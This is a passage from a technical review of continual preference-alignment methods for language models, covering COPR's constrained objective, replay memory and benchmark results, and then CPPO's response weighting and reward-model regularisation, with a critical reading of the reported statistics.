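Every constraint therefore holds exactly at the start, with *C*ᵢ = 0. To satisfy a constraint, the policy must end up no further from the old target than it was when the new task began, though it need not match that target.

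Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.88 at that point. The drift is 0.063, which becomes the threshold. If the probability then falls to 0.70, the drift exceeds the threshold by 0.78. But if training ends there, the next task starts with a threshold of 0.84, and a probability of 0.70 no longer counts as a violation, because each new threshold includes the drift that earlier tasks failed to prevent.

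The target stays at 0.916 throughout, so the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the original preference. A KL penalty whose reference moves with each round cannot do this.

A very good fit causes a different problem, because if the policy matched an old target perfectly, the threshold would be zero and any change to the policy would violate the constraint. Zhang and colleagues assume that every threshold is above zero, which is realistic for a large model after one pass through the data.

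### Why a multiplier rises

To handle the constraints, COPR turns each into a penalty with its own weight λᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left[J_t(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta)\right]$$

Training minimises the same expression over the parameters and maximises it over the multipliers. When drift on an old task exceeds its threshold, *C*ᵢ is positive, so a larger λᵢ increases the expression. The maximisation therefore raises λᵢ, which increases the penalty on further drift. When drift is below the threshold, *C*ᵢ is negative, and the maximisation lowers λᵢ, which lets the policy change more to fit the new task.

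The multipliers must not become negative, or the objective would reward forgetting. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues write λᵢ as an exponential and take gradient steps on its logarithm. The derivative of λᵢ*C*ᵢ with respect to log λᵢ is λᵢ*C*ᵢ itself, which gives the first update rule:

$$\log\lambda_i\;\leftarrow\;\log\lambda_i+\alpha\,\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta)$$

The second is ordinary gradient descent on the parameters:

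$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\frac{\eta}{\Lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\left[J_t(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta)\right],\qquad \Lambda=1+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lambda_i$$

Here α and η are step sizes. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.001, η to 0.00005 and β to 0.5, and use batches of 64 samples.

Dividing by Λ keeps large multipliers from producing very large steps. It also sets each task's share of the step. With one old task, the new task's loss has half the total weight when the multiplier is 1 and a quarter when it is 3. With nine old tasks, each with a multiplier of 1, the new task has a tenth. A long sequence of tasks could therefore slow new learning even if the policy had forgotten nothing.

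The threshold is a constant, so it doesn't appear in the gradient for θ and affects only the multiplier. Because the multiplier is an exponential, it is never zero, and the penalty always pulls the policy towards the old targets, even when drift is well below the threshold. In standard constrained optimisation, a constraint that is satisfied with slack has a multiplier of zero and doesn't affect the solution. COPR's constraints are closer to adjustable penalties, and the procedure can finish a task with some of them violated.

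### How fast the weights adapt

According to Zhang and colleagues, the multipliers respond rapidly to forgetting, which avoids the imbalance that a fixed ratio between old and new tasks can cause. How fast they respond depends heavily on the size of the drift. In the example, the excess of 0.78 raises a multiplier of 1 by less than 0.1% in one step. If the excess lasted for 400 steps, roughly the length of the last task in their experiments, the multiplier would reach only about 1.45.

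Real answers can produce much larger numbers. A change of 0.1 in the log-probability of each word fragment adds up to 10 over an answer of 100 fragments. If the gap between A and B widened by that much, the drift would be about 49 and the multiplier would rise by about 5% in a single step. The paper's equations use the probability of the whole answer, but its plot of the average probability gap between preferred and rejected answers has a scale running to 0.2, and whole answers of normal length are rarely that probable. The code may therefore average over fragments, which would make the multipliers react slowly.

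The rule also responds unevenly because, for a given violation, a multiplier's logarithm changes at a rate proportional to the multiplier. The logarithm changes four times as fast at a multiplier of 4 as at 1, and a tenth as fast at 0.1. If an old task has stayed below its threshold for a long time, its multiplier may have become so small that it increases only slowly when forgetting begins.

A larger α would speed this up, but the measurements are noisy. The first two tasks in the experiments have 35,200 and 14,800 training samples, so a 5% replay memory holds 1,760 and 740 of them when the third task adds 24,900 new samples. If the developer shuffles everything together, a batch of 64 contains on average about four samples from the first task and fewer than two from the second. One unusual pair could then change the measured drift a lot. A small α spreads the effect over many batches. Zhang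 and colleagues recommend a value between 0.0001 and 0.01, after finding that 0.1 gave worse results.

### What the memory contains

For each remembered sample, COPR stores the prompt, the candidate answers and their target probabilities. Zhang and colleagues put the extra storage at fewer than *t* numbers per sample, but the count depends on how many candidates there are. Each candidate needs one number, though the last can be calculated from the others because the probabilities sum to one. If all 2,500 samples in the example above had two candidates each, storing every target would take 5,000 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes. A copy of an old policy with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

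The target for task *i* depends on π_{i−1}, so COPR computes and stores the target while that policy is still available. To replay old candidates, the developer runs only the current policy and compares its probabilities with the stored ones. The random width of the scores is fixed along with the target, so replaying a pair doesn't change the strength of the preference.

Learning the new task still requires the latest reference policy, so Zhang and colleagues count two models in training, the policy and its reference, compared with four for PPO. The new task's targets do not change during the task, so a developer short of memory could compute them all in one pass and then unload the reference.

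COPR still needs some old text, because the stored probabilities are useless without the answers they refer to. The statement that historical data are unavailable can therefore only mean that most of them are unavailable. If a contract requires the developer to delete every old conversation, COPR loses its constraints.

COPR trains on the same stored 5% that it uses to measure drift, so this sample doesn't give a fair estimate of forgetting on the other 95%. The policy can learn to reproduce the stored answers' probabilities while changing its behaviour on similar prompts outside the memory. A second random sample of old prompts, kept out of training, would be a better check.

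### Replay with a fixed target

Plain replay, often called experience replay, trains on old samples again with their original labels and loss. COPR does much the same but uses a stored distribution in place of the label. If the multipliers never changed, the two methods would otherwise differ mostly in their loss.

That difference matters most with DPO, which sets no limit on the gap between two answers. Zhang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of replayed answers across three tasks and found that DPO considerably increased the average gap between preferred and rejected answers.

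A finite target would not prevent this if the developer recomputed it from each new policy. Suppose the policy in the example reaches its target of 0.916, and the next task applies the same preference with the new policy as its reference. The target for A would rise to 0.967, and after another such task to 0.988, because one human judgement would have been counted three times. COPR avoids this by keeping the target computed from the policy that preceded the original task.

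Another way to stop the gap from widening is the ranking loss of RRHF, a 2023 method that Zhang and colleagues also tested:

$$\max\big(0,\;\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)$$

This loss is zero whenever the preferred answer is even slightly more probable than the other, so replay cannot push a correctly ordered pair further apart. But the policy in the example already gives A a probability of 0.8, so using this loss to train on people's preference for A would not change the policy. COPR's target would still raise A's probability.

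### Penalties on changing the parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, protects old tasks without replaying their data. After a task, it estimates how important each parameter was to the old behaviour and makes later changes to important parameters more costly. In its usual form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{c}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$$

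where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ₖ is the Fisher information for parameter *k*, a measure of how sharply the model's old outputs respond to a small change in that parameter. A simpler method, online L2 regularisation, gives every parameter the same importance.

EWC suits a developer who has to delete old conversations, because it no longer needs the text after estimating the importance values. It does need the old parameters and an importance value for each, which is 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also protects the model's answers only indirectly, by penalising changes to the parameters. Many different settings of a large model's parameters produce nearly the same answers, so EWC can penalise harmless changes. It can also miss harmful ones, because importance values measured at the old parameters become less accurate as the model moves away from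 them.

COPR penalises changes in the policy's output and does not directly constrain its parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore class it as function regularisation, unlike EWC, which regularises weights. COPR depends just as much on its replay memory, which this label does not cover.

### Distillation of old outputs

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. In continual learning, it can be used to keep a model close to its own past behaviour. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) records the old model's outputs on the new task's examples before training begins, then penalises drift from them. This requires no old data, but the new examples may be only loosely related to the old task. For example, a model's outputs on film reviews contain little information about how it answers medical questions.

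DER++, from 2020, is closer to COPR. It stores old examples with their correct labels and the model's logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and replays both. Like COPR, it keeps a record of earlier behaviour and needs no old model. But if the policy reached only 0.88 for A when its target was 0.916, distillation from the stored logits would preserve the 0.88, whereas COPR stores the 0.916, so later training can still correct what the model failed to learn in the first round. However, the target is only as good as the scoring rule behind it, and faithful distillation would at least preserve behaviour that somebody has tested.

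Logits also contain more information than COPR's targets. For an answer of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a full set of logits contains 5 million numbers, while COPR stores one. Logits determine the probability of every possible next token, but COPR's target describes only the candidates' probabilities relative to one another. A policy could therefore satisfy COPR's constraint perfectly and still give all the old candidates far less probability than before.

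The likelihood loss partly protects against this on the current task, but the constraints for old tasks contain no such term. A policy that learned to summarise posts might therefore keep the right preference between two summaries while becoming unlikely to produce either. Adding the likelihood loss to the replayed samples would address this, but the policy might overfit a small set of old answers.

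### From the preprint to the 2025 method

The stored target was there from the start, but Zhang and colleagues changed most of what surrounds it.

| | 2023 preprint | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for ranked answers | evenly spaced, or drawn from a normal distribution | evenly spaced, fixed width | evenly spaced, random width |
| Distance from the target | KL divergence | KL divergence | squared log differences |
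| Weight of old tasks | fixed by the mix of samples | Lagrange multipliers | Lagrange multipliers |
| Allowed drift | no threshold | measured at the start of each task | measured at the start of each task |

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues kept 1% of each old task's data and mixed it with the new data. Each new sample added a fitting loss, each old sample added a loss for departing from its stored target, and all samples were weighted equally. If all tasks were the same size, each old task would therefore have about a hundredth of the new task's influence. Under the later objective, an old task with a multiplier of 1 has the same weight as the new task, however few of its samples are kept.

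The preprint also included a scoring module, an extra output on the policy that learned from human comparisons to rate answers. The module could rank unlabelled answers, and COPR could train on those rankings. The 2025 method omits the module. It would have reduced the need for human labelling, but its mistakes would have entered the stored targets, and later constraints would have preserved them.

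The 2024 version of COPR added multipliers and thresholds, with a default replay rate of 5%. The division by Λ comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance helpfulness against a limit on harm. COPR applies the same technique to a limit on forgetting.

The 2025 version replaced the KL divergence in both the fitting loss and the constraints, and introduced the random width. Average accuracy on the three-task benchmark rose only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.778, while backward transfer improved from −0.029 to −0.019, which is consistent with better retention. However, Zhang and colleagues changed the loss and the scores together, so it is unclear from this comparison which change was responsible.

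## How well COPR works in experiments

Zhang and colleagues built two benchmarks for COPR from existing preference datasets, one for task-incremental and one for domain-incremental learning. On both benchmarks, COPR's average accuracy is close to that of iterated RLHF and above that of DPO with replay. Some of these gaps are small compared with the reported spreads, and the scores come from automatic judges.

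### The two benchmarks and their judges

In the task benchmark, a model learns three tasks one after another. The main experiments use Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters.

| Stage | Dataset | Task | Training samples | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HH-RLHF | answer a question helpfully and harmlessly | 35,200 | SteamSHP, a preference model with 2.7 billion parameters |
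| 2 | Reddit TL;DR | summarise a post | 14,800 | a GPT-J reward model with 6.7 billion parameters |
| 3 | IMDB | continue a film review in a positive tone | 24,900 | DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier with 70 million parameters |

HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues use only its single-turn dialogues to keep the three datasets closer in size. They test on 1,000 prompts per task. The film task involves less human judgement than the other two because its data are reviews labelled positive or negative, and its judge measures only how positive the text is.

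The domain benchmark uses Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of 385,000 preferences between answers in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Zhang and colleagues chose the three groups of areas by training a reward model on each area and measuring how much worse it did on the others.

SteamSHP is the judge in four of the six stages, including all three stages of this benchmark and the dialogue task. Zhang and colleagues report that it was trained on SHP and HH-RLHF. It is therefore a good test of whether a model has learned the preferences in those datasets, but a poor test of whether other people would like the answers. If the annotators favoured confident or long answers, both the model and SteamSHP could have learned that preference.

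### Results on the three tasks

The table gives the 2025 results after the last stage. EWC and DER++ are applied here to supervised fine-tuning on the best answers. CPPO is an earlier method that keeps updating a reward model and trains the policy with PPO.

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | 0.786 (mean of its three task scores) | – |
| COPR | 0.778 ± 0.0045 | −0.019 ± 0.0025 |
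| DPO with replay | 0.758 ± 0.0086 | −0.024 ± 0.0047 |
| DER++ | 0.743 ± 0.0052 | −0.018 ± 0.0045 |
| CPPO | 0.742 ± 0.0251 | −0.031 ± 0.0044 |
| EWC | 0.736 ± 0.0058 | −0.013 ± 0.0051 |
| IPO with replay | 0.736 ± 0.0088 | −0.028 ± 0.0031 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.725 ± 0.0065 | −0.011 ± 0.0025 |
| Fine-tuning on each task in turn | 0.720 ± 0.0044 | −0.043 ± 0.0084 |

The figure for plain fine-tuning seems wrong, since its three task scores average 0.708. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that every preference-training method beats every method based on fine-tuning, but in their own results DER++, which is based on fine-tuning, scores above IPO and RRHF and level with CPPO.

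They do not define the figures after the ± signs. They used three random seeds for the robustness tests in the 2024 version, so the figures may be standard deviations over three runs. On that assumption, the gap between COPR and DPO is several times its standard error:

$$\frac{0.778-0.758}{\sqrt{(0.0045^2+0.0086^2)/3}}\approx 3.6$$

COPR's lead over CPPO is larger, at 0.036, but CPPO's scores vary so much that the ratio is only 2.4. With three runs per method, the ratio has to reach about 3 or 4 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. COPR's lead over DPO is probably real on this benchmark, but its lead over CPPO is uncertain.

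The comparison with iterated RLHF is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues treat iterated RLHF as an upper bound and find COPR's performance comparable. The difference in average accuracy is 0.008, but the spreads for iterated RLHF on the three tasks are 0.055, 0.043 and 0.074, so the true average for iterated RLHF could be well above COPR's or somewhat below it. The results do support the claim that COPR gave much steadier scores without retraining on all the old data.

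COPR's lead over DPO also varies by task. It is 0.038 on dialogue, 0.014 on summaries and 0.008 on film reviews. Only the dialogue gap is larger than the two methods' spreads, and it accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall lead. A different judge for dialogue could therefore change the overall lead considerably.

### Better learning or less forgetting?

EWC and RRHF have better backward transfer than COPR, and DER++ has about the same, but models trained with these methods had learned less that they could forget. Subtracting backward transfer from the average final score on the first two tasks gives the average score just after the model learned each one. This is about 0.85 for COPR, 0.83 for DPO, 0.79 for EWC and 0.78 for RRHF.

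The same calculation helps to explain COPR's lead over DPO. At the end of training, COPR leads by an average of 0.026 on dialogue and summaries. It already led by 0.021 when it had just learned them, so only 0.005 of the lead comes from forgetting less. On this evidence, COPR's advantage over DPO comes mainly from learning new preferences better. That is useful to a developer, but the stored targets are meant to reduce forgetting.

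COPR also lost more on dialogue than its small average loss suggests. Its published averages imply that its dialogue scores after the first and second stages averaged about 0.92. The dialogue score must have been highest after the first stage, because COPR's forgetting measure and backward transfer have the same size. It ended at 0.866, a fall of at least 0.05. Backward transfer is only −0.019 because the summary score rose during the film stage and offset part of this loss.

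In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues measured scores every 50 steps and found that performance on the preceding task dropped sharply each time a new one began. COPR's scores dropped less than those of the other preference methods. These measurements are more direct evidence of protection against forgetting than the final averages, although they come from validation sets of only 200 prompts per task.

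### Results across subject areas

On the domain benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.890 for CPPO, 0.879 for iterated RLHF and 0.877 for COPR. DPO with replay scores 0.858 and plain fine-tuning 0.832. The spreads for CPPO and iterated RLHF are 0.042 and 0.049, several times the gaps among the top three methods, so the order of those three is weak evidence of which is best.

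Even COPR's lead over DPO is unclear here. The gap is 0.019, almost the same as on the task benchmark, but the spread is 0.022 for DPO and 0.010 for COPR. If these are standard deviations over three runs, the gap is only 1.4 times its standard error. COPR is more clearly ahead of IPO (0.849) and plain fine-tuning.

COPR's backward transfer is −0.001, with a spread of 0.011, so any forgetting is too small to detect. But plain fine-tuning loses only 0.022, about half as much as on the task benchmark. Although the groups were chosen to be difficult, learning to answer questions about one set of subjects apparently does limited damage to answers about another.

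CPPO does much better on this benchmark than on the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reward model, which handles changes of subject well but limits performance when the task changes. They still prefer COPR because it doesn't require training a separate reward model.

### Which parts of COPR matter

The ablation experiments remove or replace one component at a time on the task benchmark.

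| Version of COPR | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Every multiplier fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| Replay in place of the constraints | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| No loss for fitting the new target | 0.733 | −0.044 |
| No constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

Removing the constraints does the most harm, but it also removes all use of old data, so a large drop was likely whatever form the constraints took. The replay version is a better test, and it scores slightly below DPO with replay at 0.758. Without the constraints, then, COPR's new loss shows no advantage over DPO.

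It is less clear what the replay version does. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe it as applying the fitting loss to old samples. That loss has the same gradient as a constraint with a fixed multiplier, because the threshold is a constant. If so, the two versions differ mainly in how much weight they give old samples, which would explain their similar results.

Most of COPR's benefit appears to come from letting the multipliers change. With every multiplier fixed at 1, it scores 0.759, almost exactly the same as DPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adjusting the strength of the constraints works better than keeping it constant.

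Another of their experiments casts doubt on this conclusion. In the 2024 version, COPR scored 0.774 at the default multiplier step size α of 0.001, and 0.761 with fixed multipliers. Reducing α to 0.0001 should make the multipliers nearly constant, at least for moderate drift, and bring the score close to 0.761, but COPR still scored 0.772. Perhaps the multipliers started at a value other than 1, and that value worked better. Zhang and colleagues do not give the starting value or show how the multipliers changed. Testing several fixed values would show whether the adaptation is necessary.

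The 2024 experiments also varied β, the strength of the KL penalty.

| β | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.694 |

The collapse at β = 5 makes sense because the target gives the policy almost nothing to learn. With two candidates and that version's fixed scores of ±0.5, the target changes the odds between them by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but only 1.2 at β = 5. Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0.1 to 1. They report no search over β for DPO, which has its own β, so some of COPR's lead may come from better tuning.

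### Variety of wording

Zhang and colleagues expect the bounded targets to keep a model's answers varied, whereas DPO's widening gaps make them repetitive. To check, they compared the generated text with human writing on four measures.

| Measure | Human | COPR | RRHF with replay | DPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 (share of word pairs that are different) | 0.686 | 0.661 | 0.497 | 0.419 |
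| MSTTR (share of different words in a passage of fixed length) | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.599 | 0.541 |
| Entropy (unpredictability of the wording) | 6.530 | 6.322 | 5.146 | 4.276 |
| Self-BLEU (overlap between answers; lower is more varied) | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.192 |

The differences are large and all in the same direction. COPR's text is about as varied as human writing, and DPO's is the most repetitive. The table doesn't report the spread across runs, but a few more runs would probably show similar gaps.

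The comparison leaves out the initial policy's scores, so readers can't tell how much variety each method removed. The measures also count words and don't capture differences of opinion. A model could phrase the majority's view in many ways and never express any other, so good scores are consistent with avoiding preference collapse but don't establish it.

### Ratings by GPT-4 and people

GPT-4 and human assessors rated COPR, DPO and RRHF from 1 to 5 for relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety. Zhang and colleagues report that both strongly supported COPR and that DPO scored especially low on coherence. They present the ratings only as charts, without averages or the number of answers, so the size of COPR's advantage is hard to judge.

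In the COPR experiments, GPT-4 rated each pair of answers in both orders because its ratings can depend on which answer comes first. In the paper's example, an answer about the Roman emperor Nero received 3 for relevance when it came second and 4 when it came first. However, the prompt printed in the paper for the reversed order leaves out helpfulness, so the helpfulness ratings may not have been corrected for order.

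The human ratings do not seem to be independent of GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues describe the human evaluation as "modified based on the results of the GPT-4 assessment". If the assessors saw GPT-4's ratings and corrected them, agreement between the two is weak evidence. In an earlier comparison of COPR with DPO, human assessors judged several answers to be ties that GPT-4 had counted as wins for COPR.

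It is also unclear which version of COPR the ratings apply to. The nine sample answers from COPR in the 2025 paper, three for each task, are identical to those in the 2024 paper, although Zhang and colleagues changed both the loss and the scoring rule between the two papers. The samples almost certainly came from the earlier model, and the ratings may have too.

One of these samples shows that GPT-4's ratings could be lenient about factual errors. The prompt is the start of a review of *The Dead*, John Huston's last film. COPR's continuation describes *The Dead* as Huston's next film and gets the plot wrong. GPT-4 rated it 4.75 out of 5, against 4.0 for DPO's continuation, a sentence fragment. COPR's continuation is certainly more fluent, but its rating hardly reflects its errors.

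### Other task orders, models and memory sizes

The robustness tests used the 2024 version, whose default average accuracy was 0.774. Zhang and colleagues tried four of the six possible task orders.

| Task order | Average accuracy | Average incremental accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, summaries, films | 0.774 | 0.842 | −0.029 |
| Dialogue, films, summaries | 0.781 | 0.820 | −0.027 |
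| Summaries, dialogue, films | 0.762 | 0.812 | −0.049 |
| Films, summaries, dialogue | 0.784 | 0.746 | −0.006 |

They conclude that COPR is robust to task order because average accuracy changes little. But it varies by 0.022 across orders, which is more than the 0.016 by which this version led DPO in the default order. Forgetting varies more, from 0.006 to 0.049. They ran no other method in the alternative orders, so these tests don't show whether COPR would keep its lead.

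Average incremental accuracy depends on task order because film reviews receive much lower scores than dialogue, about 0.68 against 0.86. Training on film reviews first lowers the average at every stage, even when the final model is just as good. The measure is therefore unsuitable for comparing orders, though it can be used to compare methods trained in the same order.

COPR was also tested on three other models of similar size. Average accuracy was 0.751 on GPT-J-6B, 0.772 on OPT-6.7B and 0.796 on Llama 2-7B, the newest of the three. GPT-J-6B had the lowest accuracy but also the least forgetting, at 0.006. Forgetting on Llama 2-7B was 0.029, the same as on the original Llama. These tests again had no baselines, so the good result on Llama 2-7B may reflect a better starting model rather than COPR.

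For the size of the replay memory, the results were as follows.

| Share of old data kept | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.764 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.784 |
| Backward transfer | −0.041 | −0.022 | −0.029 | −0.019 |

A 1% memory contains only about 500 samples by the final stage, so an average accuracy of 0.764 is quite good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that COPR doesn't depend heavily on a large memory. But forgetting is twice as high with a 1% memory as with a 10% memory, and the larger memory raises accuracy by 0.020, as much as COPR's lead over DPO in the 2025 results. The slightly better score at 2% than at 5% is probably noise.

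### Near-zero forgetting in the preprint

COPR's results looked more impressive in the first experiments than in later papers. In the 2023 preprint, Zhang and colleagues kept only 1% of old data and reported backward transfer of +0.006 for COPR with evenly spaced scores and −0.021 with scores from a normal distribution. DPO's backward transfer was −0.026, similar to its results in the later papers.

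The later versions did not reproduce this. With the same 1% memory, the 2024 version had backward transfer of −0.041, despite its new constraints and adaptive multipliers. The preprint gives no spreads, so chance may have played a part. Its summary and film scores are also much higher, although its dialogue scores are not. For example, COPR's film score is 0.876 in the preprint and 0.679 in the 2024 version. The reason is unclear, so absolute scores should not be compared across versions.

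In the preprint, the improvement reflects a lower starting point. Just after learning each of the first two tasks, the version with evenly spaced scores averaged about 0.85 on them, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.90 for COPR with normally distributed scores, and it then gained a little. Another experiment in the preprint replaced some human labels with the model's own rankings. It also showed no forgetting, but it used the domain benchmark, where forgetting is slight anyway.

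Most of the baseline scores are identical in the 2024 and 2025 papers. Zhang and colleagues apparently kept the old results for those methods while they continued to improve COPR. This is common practice, but it means there have been more chances to tune COPR to the benchmark than the other methods.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Seven-billion-parameter models from 2022 and 2023 are small and dated by current standards, and larger models may forget less. Three stages are also too few to show whether COPR learns new tasks more slowly as old ones accumulate.

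The biggest omission from the experiments is a test of conflicting preferences. Each prompt in the task benchmark specifies the task, such as writing a summary or giving a film text a positive ending, so a policy can satisfy all three datasets by responding differently to each kind of prompt. The subject areas in the domain benchmark also have different questions, so a preference for detailed legal answers need not conflict with one for short cooking tips.

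Real users may disagree about how to answer the same question, but neither benchmark contains such a case. For example, one group may prefer a blunt answer to a question about their health, and a later group may prefer a gentle one. COPR would then have a stored target that favours the blunt answer and a new target that favours the gentle one, and the scores don't show which answer the model would end up favouring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from particular groups, such as native English speakers, whose values others may not share.

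All this evidence comes from the team that designed COPR. A brief search found no independent replication and no later paper that clearly uses COPR as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues released code with the 2024 version, so other researchers could repeat at least those experiments, ideally with a judge that had not learned from the training data. In later work on the same problem, *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method preserves alignment quality and earlier knowledge better than existing lifelong learning methods when a model learns multiple alignment tasks in sequence.

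## Continual reinforcement learning with an updated reward model

Continual Proximal Policy Optimisation (CPPO), a baseline in the COPR experiments, uses a reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop, which COPR does without. In *CPPO* (2024), which has the same lead author as COPR, Zhang, Lei and colleagues explain that when a new dataset arrives, the developer first updates the reward model and then continues training the latest policy against it. Because the reward model can score any response, the policy trains on answers it has just generated, and CPPO needs no replay memory. However, forgetting can occur in both the reward model and the policy, rather than in the policy alone.

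### One objective for learning and retention

For task *t*, the previous policy π_{t−1} answers the new prompts and the updated reward model scores the answers. CPPO then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha(x,y)\,L_i^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-\beta(x,y)\,L_i^{\text{KR}}(\theta)-c\,L_i^{\text{VF}}(\theta)\Big]$$

averaged over the responses *y* and the tokens (word fragments) *y*ᵢ in each. The first term is PPO's usual learning term:

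$$L_i^{\text{CLIP}}=\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here ρᵢ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The advantage *A*ᵢ estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. The experiments use ε = 0.2, so raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further, which keeps each update small.

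The second term penalises departure from the previous policy:

$$L_i^{\text{KR}}=\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\log \pi_{t-1}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big)^2$$

The penalty is 0.48 whether a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The third term is the squared error of the value model, a part of PPO that predicts the expected reward, and *c* is a constant.

In this objective, β is a weight that CPPO computes for each response, not the KL coefficient that β denotes in earlier formulas. CPPO keeps the ordinary KL penalty as a separate setting, with a coefficient that starts at 0.1 in the main experiment.

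Zhang and colleagues use squared differences instead of a full KL divergence to save memory. For a batch of 512 summaries with 50 tokens each and a vocabulary of 50,000, the full KL divergence would require storing 1.28 billion probabilities. The squared difference uses only the tokens that the policy generated, so 25,600 numbers are enough.

### Five kinds of response

PPO treats all sampled responses alike. CPPO sorts them by their probability under the policy and by their reward. A value counts as high or low if it is more than *k* = 0.85 standard deviations above or below the mean.

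| Kind | Probability | Reward | Learning weight α | Retention weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | high | high | raised | raised |
| Overfitting | high | low | raised | lowered |
| High-variance | low | high | raised | lowered |
| Noisy | low | low | lowered | lowered |
| Normal | at least one is near the mean | | 1 | 1 |

A high-performance response is something the policy already does well, so CPPO both reinforces and preserves it. An overfitting response is a bad answer that the policy gives often, and a strong retention penalty would hinder the policy from unlearning it. A high-variance response is a good answer that the policy rarely gives, and retention would keep it rare. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy responses encourage over-optimisation, so CPPO reduces their influence on both terms.

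Most responses are unaffected. If probability and reward were independent and normally distributed, about 84% of responses would fall into the normal group and about 4% into each of the other groups.

The sorting compares rewards across different prompts, but people compared only answers to the same prompt. If the mean covers the whole batch, as the published algorithm suggests, a response may count as high-reward only because the reward model scores every answer to that prompt highly. COPR's targets do not have this problem.

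### Fixed rules and learned weights

The heuristic version of CPPO changes the weights in proportion to distance from the mean. Let *z* be that distance divided by *k* standard deviations, so that *z* = 1 at the edge of the normal range. Then

$$\text{raised weight}=\min(2.5,\;z),\qquad \text{lowered weight}=\max(0.5,\;2-z)$$

with *z* measured on probability for α and on reward for β. Take an overfitting response whose probability is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and whose reward is 1.7 below. Both distances give *z* = 2, so α is 2 and β is 0.5. The formulas printed for high-variance responses appear to have a sign error, because they would make α negative and raise β, the opposite of the stated strategy.

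The learned version gives each response two parameters, one for each weight, and learns them by gradient descent. A sigmoid function keeps the weights between 0.5 and 2.5. The loss has a squared term that keeps the weights close to 1 and a second term that pushes them above or below the weights of normal responses, according to the table. CPPO discards the parameters after each batch. With a small policy, learning the parameters takes about 8 seconds per batch, while generating the responses takes about 400 seconds.

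These weights are learned only in a narrow sense, because the loss depends on each response's kind but not on how extreme its reward is or whether the policy is improving. At the minimum of the loss, all responses of one kind in a batch would have the same weight. The heuristic weights contain more information about each response, though the learned ones did slightly better in the experiments.

### A penalty measured on new prompts

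Zhang and colleagues' ideal objective measured retention on old prompts. They then assumed that old data would be unavailable, and their published algorithm uses only responses to new prompts. Like the ordinary KL penalty, the retention term therefore protects old behaviour only if limiting change on new prompts also limits change on old ones.

Researchers disagree about how closely they do. *RL's Razor* supports a close link: *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned policy on the new task accurately predicts forgetting. But Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that such a measure is a good proxy only when the old and new prompts are similar enough. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

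$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum response length and the average divergence per token is measured on the old task. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee.

Luo and colleagues also trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and geometry. Across three model sizes, a KL penalty on the current task reduced learning but did not reliably improve final accuracy, although it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. Divergence on new prompts may predict how much a training run forgets even if penalising it does little to prevent forgetting, which would make the two papers easier to reconcile.

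CPPO's main experiment uses the same summarising task on two sets of Reddit posts, so new prompts are a reasonable substitute for old ones. They would be a worse substitute if the task changed from dialogue to film reviews. This may partly explain why CPPO did better on COPR's domain benchmark than on its task benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the reward model.

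### Protecting the reward model

If the reward model forgets what people preferred in the first domain, a policy that follows it closely will forget too. CPPO updates the reward model with Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, developed for image recognition. Like EWC, MAS penalises changes to important parameters, but it measures importance by how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the parameter. For a model with a single output *F*, the importance of parameter *k* over *N* examples is

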